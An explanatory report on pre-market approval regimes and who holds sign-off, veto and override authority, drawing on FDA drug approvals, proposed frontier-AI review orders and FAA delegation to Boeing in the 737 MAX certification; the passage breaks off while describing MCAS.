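# Pre-Market Approval of High-Risk Technologies and Who Holds Sign-Off Authority

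## The separate powers in an approval regime

Pre-market approval is a rule that a product may not be sold, used or released to the public until an authority has agreed. In the United States, new medicines, new aircraft designs and some exported goods need this kind of approval, and since about 2023 lawmakers and researchers have debated whether the most capable AI models should too. An approval regime involves several separate powers, which different people can hold.

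### How approval differs from other controls

A government can deal with a dangerous product through liability, disclosure duties or recall, all of which let the maker start selling without prior approval. Liability lets injured people sue the maker. Disclosure duties require the maker to publish or report certain facts, such as ingredients or test results, but the maker still decides whether to sell. Recall removes a product already on the market.

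The U.S. Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was largely a labeling law. Officials could seize mislabeled drugs and prosecute the sellers, as counsel told the Supreme Court at an oral argument in 1973, but no agency cleared a drug before sale. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake oil liniment in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine. Congress introduced clearance before sale in 1938, after an untested medicine killed a number of people.

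*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) defines modern approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results, but this was a disclosure duty rather than approval regulation because no permission depended on the results. When permission does depend on them, a firm has reason to test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard for release than the firm would set for itself. A firm with further products in development also has reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the final decision.

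Researchers at the AI Now Institute argue in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that rich technology companies can budget for fines each year, whereas a company that needs approval to enter the market cannot pay its way past a refusal. That seems right, though their objection is partly to the size of the fines. A government can also use both fines and approval. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, approval coexists with liability and other controls in many industries, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspects factories, collects injury reports and takes drugs off the market.

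### One product and the powers it meets

Suppose a small company has invented a migraine pill and wants to sell it in the United States.

Someone must first decide whether a product needs approval at all. For drugs, Congress wrote the test: approval is required for a "new drug", which is roughly one that qualified experts do not generally recognize as safe and effective. The FDA applies that test, and the courts settle disputes about it. In *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a company's argument that its older products, including capsules made from an extract of citrus skins, were exempt from the requirement to prove effectiveness. In other regimes, one official decides what is covered. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models".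 The director of the National Security Agency designates these AI models because of their cyber capabilities, after consulting other officials.

The next power is over the evidence. The migraine company runs its own trials and submits full reports of them, as the U.S. Code section *New drugs* requires, so it will usually know the pill better than the people judging it. Lawmakers can set different requirements. For new industrial chemicals, the law requires no particular tests, only whatever information the company already has, according to the *Day 90 Report* (2016) from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA staff often have to estimate a chemical's dangers from its structure and from similar substances.

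Checking the evidence is a separate job from producing it. Government scientists check the evidence for the pill. Under delegation, which is used for aircraft, a government grants some of its checking or signing power to private persons, often employees of the regulated firm. Debates about AI raise two other possible checkers. One is an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests a developer's model or reviews its risk assessment. The other is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body of firms that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. The usual example is FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

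Sign-off authority is the power to give the final approval that makes a product lawful to release. Its holder can rank several levels above the people who review the data, who may only be able to recommend a decision. The drug statute assigns this authority to "the Secretary", meaning the Secretary of Health and Human Services, although FDA officials exercise it day to day.

A veto is the power to stop a release no matter what the other participants decide. Anyone whose signature is required has a veto, because they can refuse to sign. But a person may have a veto without being able to approve a product. An objection is weaker than a veto or a required signature. When the Defense Department opposes an export license, it can escalate the dispute through a series of committees, but the other departments can outvote it.

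Override is the power of a higher official, body or court to reverse an approval or a refusal. If the FDA refuses to approve the pill, the Secretary, who oversees the agency, or a court could reverse that decision. An appeal is an affected party's request for such a reversal. Under the U.S. Code, the migraine company can demand a hearing and then, within 60 days of a refusal, petition a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Only applicants can use this provision, and only against refusals and withdrawals of approval, so a patient who thinks the FDA should have refused the pill cannot appeal under it.

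If later evidence shows that the pill is unsafe, the Secretary must withdraw approval after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. If the hazard to public health is imminent, the Secretary may suspend approval immediately, and Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate that power. Withdrawal is effective only if someone can still recall the product. It would achieve little against an open-weight AI model, because the developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it.

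### What silence means

Reviewers often must decide within a time limit, called a review clock, and a default rule determines what happens if they don't. This rule can matter as much as the length of the limit.

From 1938 to 1962, a new drug application took effect automatically unless the government ordered otherwise. Congress then required what the court in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson* called a "positive act of approval". The Secretary now has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the company may not sell the drug without approval even if that deadline passes. The same statute sets the opposite default for human trials, which involve a limited number of people. A company may begin a trial 30 days after submitting the required information unless the FDA stops it.

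Chemical regulation changed in the same way half a century later. Before 2016, as the law firm K&L Gates (2016) explained to its clients, a new chemical could go to market unless the EPA rejected it within 90 days. Now the EPA must make an affirmative finding. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the fees and still reach a decision. The default determines who bears the burden of missing information. The EPA can now restrict a chemical solely because information is missing, whereas under the old law that chemical would have dropped out of review.

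Deadlines are less binding than they appear, however. The EPA had 334 notices under review on the day the law changed. By September 19, 2016, it had finished with 43 of them, and the companies behind the other 291 had all asked it to pause the review period. The new default does not explain 199 of those pauses, which began under the old law, when a company could proceed if the EPA did not act by the deadline. A company facing a doubtful reviewer presumably preferred a longer negotiation to a quick restriction.

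A default can also apply to only one participant's power. Under Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), a department that sends no reasoned recommendation on an export license application within 30 days counts as having no objection, but the exporter still needs the license.

### The two kinds of error

An approver can err by approving a product it should have refused or by refusing one it should have approved. For people who needed the product in the meantime, an approval that comes years late has much the same effect as a wrongful refusal.

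The public notices wrongful approvals more readily than wrongful refusals. If the FDA approves the migraine pill and it damages livers, people can identify the injured patients, the product and the official who signed. If the FDA wrongly refuses the pill, people go on having migraines, and none of them can tell that it would have helped. Doctors also report injuries from drugs on sale, while a refused drug produces no evidence from ordinary use that might expose the mistake, unless another country approves it.

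The history of drug law fits this account. The FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* describes how Congress passed the 1938 act after deaths and the 1962 amendments after the thalidomide disaster, which the United States narrowly averted. But two cases are limited evidence, and there has also been pressure in the other direction. Czaban and Levitt write in *Drugs*, a chapter of a handbook on food and drug law, that debate from the 1980s into the early 2000s centered on speeding up drug review and led to changes including user fees and accelerated approval. Refusals and delays probably become visible when identifiable people are waiting for a particular product and have an organization to speak for them, such as a patient group or a drug company with money at stake.

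### Four things called a firm's veto

When someone claims that a company has, or should have, a veto, the claim can mean four quite different things.

Nearly every firm can decide not to sell its own product, and approval rules don't remove this power. Anthropic used it in April 2026, when it announced an AI model called Mythos but withheld it from the public as too great a threat to cybersecurity, according to the blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

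A firm may also be able to veto the review itself and release its product anyway. The migraine company can't do this, but the developer of a covered frontier model can, because the access described in the Federal Register order is voluntary and section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

A competitor's veto is a separate power that lets an existing firm block or delay a rival's entry to the market. American drug law includes a limited form of it. A patent holder who sues promptly can usually delay approval of a competing copy for up to 30 months, unless a court rules for the rival sooner.

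Another power is the ability to block a regulation itself, which firms seldom hold formally. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that a draft of the June 2026 order asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and that the signed version said 30 after industry complaints about slower releases. President Trump had also put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Neither account establishes that the lobbying caused the change, and the president could have ignored it, which he could not do with a true veto.

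Each of these powers needs a separate justification. Few people object to a developer holding back its own model, but that does not show that the developer should be able to hold back someone else's.

### Frontier models and the older regimes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models tend to be expensive to develop, open to misuse as well as good use, and capable of causing harm across whole systems. These traits explain the interest in approval, since a fine afterwards looks inadequate if a model could help someone attack a power grid. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, note that licenses are common in other high-risk industries, such as air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges "earnest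 consideration" of approval for frontier AI. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, and Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying drug regulation would work badly, partly because it is hard to define the regulated product. The US Commerce Department already has a center for testing AI models, CAISI (abbreviated CAISSI since it was renamed in 2026), but testing a model is a different power from approving it. Even the voluntary order is disputed, and a Cato Institute commentary of July 2026 argued that it might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, with standards that nobody outside can see.

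The older regimes for drugs, aircraft and exports are the closest comparisons, and they divide the powers differently. The exports row follows the 1995 order.

| | Who signs | Who can object | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The Secretary of Health and Human Services in law, FDA officials in practice | FDA reviewers; for a copy of an existing drug, the patent holder, by suing | The Secretary; a federal appeals court, if the applicant challenges a refusal or withdrawal |
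| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or manufacturers' employees acting for it | FAA staff who supervise those employees | The head of the FAA; a federal appeals court |
| Exports | The Secretary of Commerce | The Departments of State, Defense and Energy | Interagency bodies by majority vote, then the President; the order creates no right to court review |

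## Drugs: a government agency decides on the firm's evidence

The company with the migraine pill will probably spend years producing evidence and about one year waiting for the FDA to judge it. FDA staff influence the result throughout both stages, long before anyone signs a decision letter.

### From the first trial to the decision letter

The company first tests the drug on animals. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The company must wait 30 days before starting the trial, during which the FDA can block it with a "clinical hold". An ethics board responsible for each research site must also approve the trial.

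Human testing normally has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials enroll several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company designs and pays for the trials, but it usually meets FDA staff after Phase 2 to discuss what Phase 3 should measure. If it ignores their advice, it risks paying for a large trial that the same staff later find inadequate.

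The company then submits a new drug application. FDA staff have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing, and they can refuse to file the application, in which case the agency does not review it.

If the agency accepts the application, specialists divide the work. Physicians assess the benefits and harms seen in the trials, and statisticians rerun the company's analyses using data on individual patients. Toxicologists study the animal results, pharmacologists look at dosing, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug and whether each batch will be the same. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the trial sites. Each group writes a review, and more senior staff combine these into a recommendation.

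The FDA's review deadlines come mainly from the 1992 user-fee law, under which drug companies help pay for reviews and the agency commits to performance goals. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal is to decide within 10 months of the 60-day check, or within six months if the drug has priority status. The statute also sets a 180-day limit, but the agency and the company can agree to extend it, and in practice everyone follows the user-fee deadline.

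When the review ends, the company receives either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevented approval. After a complete response letter, the company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) covers this letter and the formal refusal of an application in separate sections. The difference matters for override because a company can challenge a formal refusal in a federal appeals court. To get a formal refusal, however, the company must first decline to resubmit and then go through the hearing process. Few companies do, because resubmitting is usually quicker.

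### The standard Congress wrote in 1962

The 1938 act required companies to show only that a drug was safe. In 1962 Congress amended section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to also require "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its label claims. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, strong enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug works as labeled (quoted in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*, 4th Cir. 1972).

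This wording excludes a doctor's testimony that patients seemed to improve. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* explains that a trial has to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous change, the placebo effect and biased observation. Migraine attacks, for example, end without treatment, and many patients improve on a placebo. The rule also applied to drugs already on the market. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that, in the citrus-extract case described earlier, the company offered no controlled studies of effectiveness and the FDA commissioner withdrew its approvals.

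The FDA long read the plural "investigations" to mean at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 the statute has expressly allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The agency can also grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a laboratory measure, called a surrogate endpoint, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

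Besides weak evidence of effectiveness, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists other grounds for refusing a drug, including too little information to judge safety, misleading labeling and an untrue statement of a material fact. Some of these grounds are mostly matters of fact. But competent reviewers can disagree about whether a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, so it matters who makes the final decision.

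### Who may sign

The health secretary delegates the power to approve drugs to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to lower-ranking officials. The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), a delegation document that took effect on March 30, 2026, lists the officials who may sign approvals. In the agency's drug center, the signing official's rank depends mostly on how new the drug is.

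| Type of application | Lowest-ranking officials who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Drug containing a new molecular entity (roughly, an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before) | Director or deputy director of an office, such as the Office of Neuroscience |
| New drug application without a new molecular entity | Director, deputy director or associate director of a division within such an office |
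| Generic copy | The same division officials, or the heads of certain offices in the generics program |
| Manufacturing change of a specified kind, with no clinical review | Supervisors in the offices that assess drug quality |

If the migraine pill contains a new ingredient, only a deputy director of the Office of Neuroscience or someone more senior can approve it. A division official could approve a slow-release version of an old migraine drug. The officials on the list cannot delegate this power to the physicians and statisticians who reviewed the data.

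A refusal may need a less senior signature than an approval. In the FDA's biologics center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, *Complete Review and Issuance of Action Letters* (2004) required an office director to sign approvals of novel blood products but let a division director sign complete response letters, which withhold approval. That procedure is old and covers only part of the agency. The difference makes sense if officials consider a wrongful approval more serious than a wrongful refusal, since a second senior person has to agree before a novel product reaches the public.

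None of these grants prevents a superior from taking a decision back. Under the FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2024), the commissioner may still exercise every power delegated to others. The commissioner's own authority comes largely from the health secretary, according to an FDA organizational guide (2011). Everyone from the division director up to the secretary thus has a superior who could, at least formally, make the decision instead. By custom, superiors have mostly left these decisions to their subordinates. Perrone (2026) writes in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that review scientists and their immediate supervisors, rather than political appointees, have nearly always handled approvals.

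### Committees that advise

For a difficult drug, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, usually with some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee meets in public, questions the company and the FDA's reviewers, and usually votes, but the vote does not bind the agency.

Two studies measured how often the FDA departs from these votes. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Zhang and colleagues examined 376 voting meetings held from 2008 through 2015. The meetings covered medical devices as well as drugs, and 72 percent concerned a product's initial approval, according to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the committee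 had given a favorable recommendation and the agency was more restrictive. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. The researchers found no association between disagreement and media coverage, speeches by members of the public or committee members' conflicts of interest.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs. They collected the minutes of 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 through 2021 and followed each drug until November 30, 2022. The FDA's action matched 262 (88 percent) of the 298 votes they could compare. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient. It had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees voted against, and had failed to approve only five of the 147 that they supported.

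The length of the follow-up seems to explain most of this apparent conflict. Daval and colleagues also reported each new drug's status one year after the vote. By then, 22 drugs with a favorable vote were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved eight with an unfavorable vote. The agency was therefore more restrictive than the experts in 73 percent of disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study, which also stopped counting after a year. Many companies later returned with more evidence. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. An approval two years after an unfavorable vote may reflect a new trial rather than a decision to overrule the experts.

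Even the 88 percent figure does not show how much influence the committees have, because the FDA may follow their advice or the members may reach the same conclusion the staff already had. The agency also chooses which drugs go to a committee and how to word the question. It has been consulting committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that went before a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

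### Plan B: the health secretary overrules the agency

Plan B One-Step is an emergency contraceptive pill. By 2011 women aged 17 and over could buy it without a prescription, and its maker, Teva, had applied to remove the age limit. The FDA's drug center concluded that younger teenagers could use the pill safely without a doctor, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed. On December 7, 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered her to refuse the application. Hamburg said publicly that she disagreed, but the agency rejected the application in a complete response letter to Teva.

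Sebelius gave a scientific reason. She wrote that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, and that Teva's studies had not shown that such young girls could understand the label and use the pill correctly. Critics replied that the FDA did not demand such data for other nonprescription drugs, some of them more dangerous if misused.

Sebelius had the final say within the executive branch, but a court then reversed the result. The plaintiffs could not use the drug statute's appeal provision because they were not the applicant, so they sued over the FDA's rejection of a citizen petition (a formal request to the agency) for nonprescription access. In April 2013 Judge Edward Korman of the federal district court in Brooklyn ruled in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that the secretary's decision was politically motivated and lacked scientific justification. He ordered the FDA to lift the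 restrictions. The government appealed but then dropped the appeal, and in June 2013 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step without an age limit.

The lawsuit succeeded partly because the record was unusually clear. The agency's scientists had written down their conclusion, the commissioner had endorsed it, and the secretary's reasons were in a separate document, so a judge could compare them with the agency's normal practice. Undoing the secretary's order still took about a year and a half.

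### Eteplirsen: a center director overrules the reviewers

Eteplirsen treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body makes almost none of a muscle protein called dystrophin. The main clinical study had only 12 patients. In another study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 percent to 0.44 percent of the normal level after 48 weeks. The manufacturer, Sarepta, sought accelerated approval on the theory that even a small increase would help.

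In April 2016 an advisory committee voted seven to six that the evidence on dystrophin was insufficient. The FDA's review team also opposed approval, as did Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed for a drug with a new active ingredient. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, overruled them. She wrote that the increase in dystrophin, though small, was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and that the law allowed flexibility for a rare and deadly disease. Unger considered the increase too small to matter to patients and appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes, which left the final decision to Commissioner Robert Califf. Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016, on condition that Sarepta run another trial.

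No court reviewed the decision, because only Sarepta had a statutory right to appeal and it had won approval. The contested judgment also affected later products. In 2019 and 2021, the FDA approved two similar Sarepta drugs on the same kind of dystrophin evidence.

### Aducanumab: approval on a ground the committee had not considered

Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, the high dose appeared to slow decline slightly in one trial, while the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether it could treat the positive trial as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten of the 11 members said no and the other was uncertain.

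On June 7, 2021, the agency approved the drug anyway, but on different grounds. It granted accelerated approval because aducanumab removes amyloid plaques from the brain, which officials considered reasonably likely to slow the disease. FDA staff had told the committee at the meeting that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. The agency's statisticians opposed approval. The leaders of the Office of Neuroscience and the Office of New Drugs supported it and had final authority under the normal delegation, so unlike Sebelius and Woodcock, they did not need to take the decision from the official who would ordinarily have signed.

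Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, later worked with Daval on the study of committee votes. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies, which left the drug with almost no market. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug. Medicare has no power over drug approval, but its decision not to pay for the drug outside those studies had nearly the same effect as reversing the approval.

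### Overrides in 2025 and 2026

Long public memos document the older cases. Much of the evidence for the recent ones comes from news reports based on anonymous sources, and the FDA's leadership disputed the overall picture.

The best-documented case is Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's biologics center, personally signed a letter refusing to file the application because the company's trial was not "adequate and well-controlled". BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*, citing STAT News, reports that he overruled David Kaslow, the director of the vaccines office, and other staff who thought the application deserved a review. Kaslow wrote an internal memo against the decision. BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump* says the White House summoned Commissioner Marty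 Makary two days after the refusal, and President Trump reportedly complained to him about the handling of vaccines. Within eight days of receiving the letter, Moderna had met the agency and submitted an amended application, which the FDA accepted. Pressure from above Prasad helped to reverse his decision, which may worry even people who preferred the new outcome.

Other reported overrides also favored refusal. In July 2025 the FDA rejected deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients, after Prasad reportedly overrode the head of the responsible office and her deputy and canceled a planned advisory committee meeting. BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved* describes a similar dispute in spring 2026. Staff wanted to approve a new use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, but Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the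 drug center, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The same article reports that Richard Pazdur, the agency's longtime oncology chief, was involved in the 2025 rejection of Replimune's melanoma drug. Pazdur was a career official, so not all intervention from above came from the new political leadership.

Makary denied that reviewers had been overruled. He told CNBC that every decision during his tenure had followed "the accept or reject recommendation of the primary review teams". That is hard to reconcile with the account of Kaslow's memo, unless Makary meant only final decisions, not refusals to file.

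Over the same period, FDA leaders changed who decided on some drugs from the start. Perrone reported that under a voucher program promising very fast reviews to selected companies, a committee of senior officials led by Prasad voted on approvals, and the staff reviewers had no vote. A February 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Auchincloss listed eight people whom press reports had identified as voters. George Tidmarsh, the drug center's director, and then Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, reportedly declined to sign these approvals because they had doubts about the program's legality. Dan Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, told Perrone that the law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how to organize reviews. The delegation documents partly support him, because the commissioner keeps every delegated power. They do not settle whether a fast vote by people who did not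 do the review can satisfy section 505.

Prasad left at the end of April 2026 and Makary two weeks later. By November the voting committee had "gone dormant", according to internal documents described by Reuters and cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, although the FDA replied that work under the program continued. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reported that at least 10 people had led the two review centers between the start of 2025 and Makary's departure. With that much turnover, a company planning a five-year trial program could hardly know whose view of the evidence would count when the trials ended.

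### Publishing the refusals

Outsiders can judge an override only if they can see the reasons for the decision. The FDA has long published its reviews of approved drugs, but it generally kept complete response letters for unapproved drugs confidential, so the public heard about a refusal mainly from the company.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) cites a 2015 analysis in which companies had never disclosed 85 percent of the safety and effectiveness problems named in FDA rejection letters. When the FDA asked for a new trial, companies left the request out of their press releases in about 40 percent of cases. Seven letters cited higher mortality among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned it.

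In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 letters, mostly as a guide to common mistakes. On September 4 it released another 89, for applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) called this a significant departure from past policy and warned of legal difficulties. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA, arguing that the agency had failed to remove confidential commercial information from some letters and should involve companies more. The FDA paused publication that month. In July BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the government would propose a rule to authorize the practice, with the text due in October. Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response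 letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the releases still appeared to be on hold on November 12.

A published refusal letter would help investors, patients and rival developers by giving the agency's official reasons. But it might not reveal an override, because it need not mention that the reviewers recommended approval.

### Europe separates the recommendation from the decision

In the European Union, one institution assesses the evidence for a medicine and another decides whether to approve it. For most innovative medicines, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency, whose scientific committee includes members from every EU country. Two members lead the assessment, with teams drawn from national regulators. The committee has 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, then consults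 representatives of the member states and makes the legally binding decision, normally within 67 days. A company that receives a negative opinion can ask the committee to re-examine it under different lead assessors, and it can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

The Commission nearly always follows the committee's recommendation. It has no drug reviewers of its own and must explain any departure in detail. It can still delay an approval. In November 2024 the committee recommended the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab for a limited group of patients. The Commission asked the committee to consider whether newer safety information changed its opinion. The committee did not change its opinion, and the Commission authorized the drug in April 2025.

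This arrangement makes an override easier to see. The agency publishes a summary of the committee's opinion before the Commission acts, and it also publishes assessment reports on refused medicines. If the Commission rejected the advice, the public could see which position each institution had taken. The disagreements over Moderna's vaccine and Tzield, by contrast, took place within a single agency and became public through leaks. One advantage of the American system is that it avoids the additional step. Another is that its statisticians routinely reanalyze data on individual patients, whereas European assessors have relied more on the companies' analyses.

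Eteplirsen went through both systems. The European committee recommended against it in 2018 and again after a re-examination, and the Commission refused the drug. In the United States, the committee that voted against eteplirsen could only advise, and the officials who disagreed with the committee had the power to approve the drug.

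## Aircraft: manufacturers' employees sign for the government

A manufacturer's employees may check the evidence for a new airliner, and sometimes an employee also signs off on it for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on such arrangements for decades. They drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

### Three certificates

The U.S. Code provides for three main aircraft approvals. A type certificate covers the design. A production certificate covers the factory, and the FAA grants it when the manufacturer can reliably build copies that match the approved design. An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft, which cannot enter service without it. Drug law has no general equivalent of the airworthiness certificate, since the FDA does not sign for each batch of pills. The distinction between type and airworthiness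 certificates matters because a design error affects every copy, while an assembly error may affect only one.

A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA granted one for the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, about 50 years after it certified the original 737. A rule for modified designs allowed parts of the aircraft to meet older safety standards instead of current ones.

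### How a manufacturer shows that a system is safe enough

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, one of many requirements for airliners, covers equipment failures. The worse the effects of a failure, the rarer it must be. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it. For a "hazardous" failure, which is one step less serious, the limit is about once in 10 million flight hours.

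The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which version of the requirement applies. The manufacturer then writes a certification plan that explains how it will show compliance, for example through calculations, simulator trials or flight tests. If the design is unusual or the two sides disagree, they resolve the matter in an issue paper, and the FAA must close all such papers before it certifies the aircraft. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each function could fail, classify each failure by its effects and calculate how often it would happen. Someone acting for the FAA then examines this safety assessment and, if satisfied, makes a "finding of compliance". The FAA also conducts its own flight tests before issuing the type certificate.

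The result can depend heavily on the manufacturer's assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, gives two examples concerning the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software later involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

Boeing had classified one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so the probability of that failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing met that limit by multiplying the chance of a system failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. With that multiplier, a system that failed about one time in 10,000 would pass. The panel thought the one in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice.

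Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to a faulty MCAS activation within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down, only about 1.1 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to notice a problem and three to react. The panel found no studies that supported those times. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

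### How Boeing employees come to act for the FAA

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the head of the FAA delegate testing and inspection to "a qualified private person" or to an employee that person supervises. The delegation can include issuing the certificate itself. The head of the FAA can rescind a delegation at any time (OpenJurist, *49 USC 44702*) and must reverse a delegate's action after finding it unreasonable or unwarranted (U.S. Code, 2011). The government therefore keeps full legal power to override its delegates, but FAA officials can use it only if they learn that something is wrong.

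The FAA once appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Since 2009 Boeing has instead held an Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates powers to a unit within the company. Boeing selected the unit's employees, known as unit members or authorized representatives, using FAA-approved procedures, and Boeing managers supervised them. Depending on the authorization, unit members may accept certification plans, witness tests, make findings of compliance and issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA decides which requirements apply, makes any findings it has chosen to retain, issues the type certificate and audits the unit.

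The FAA says it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry on its own. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Boeing's engineers also know the design better than anyone else. Most aviation authorities worldwide delegate some of this work.

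But supervising delegates takes expertise too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some may have been new to the job. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's airliner programs. They had to audit the unit and make the findings the FAA had retained, and the panel doubted there were enough of them to do both.

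### How MCAS became more dangerous

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, so the nose tended to rise too easily in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

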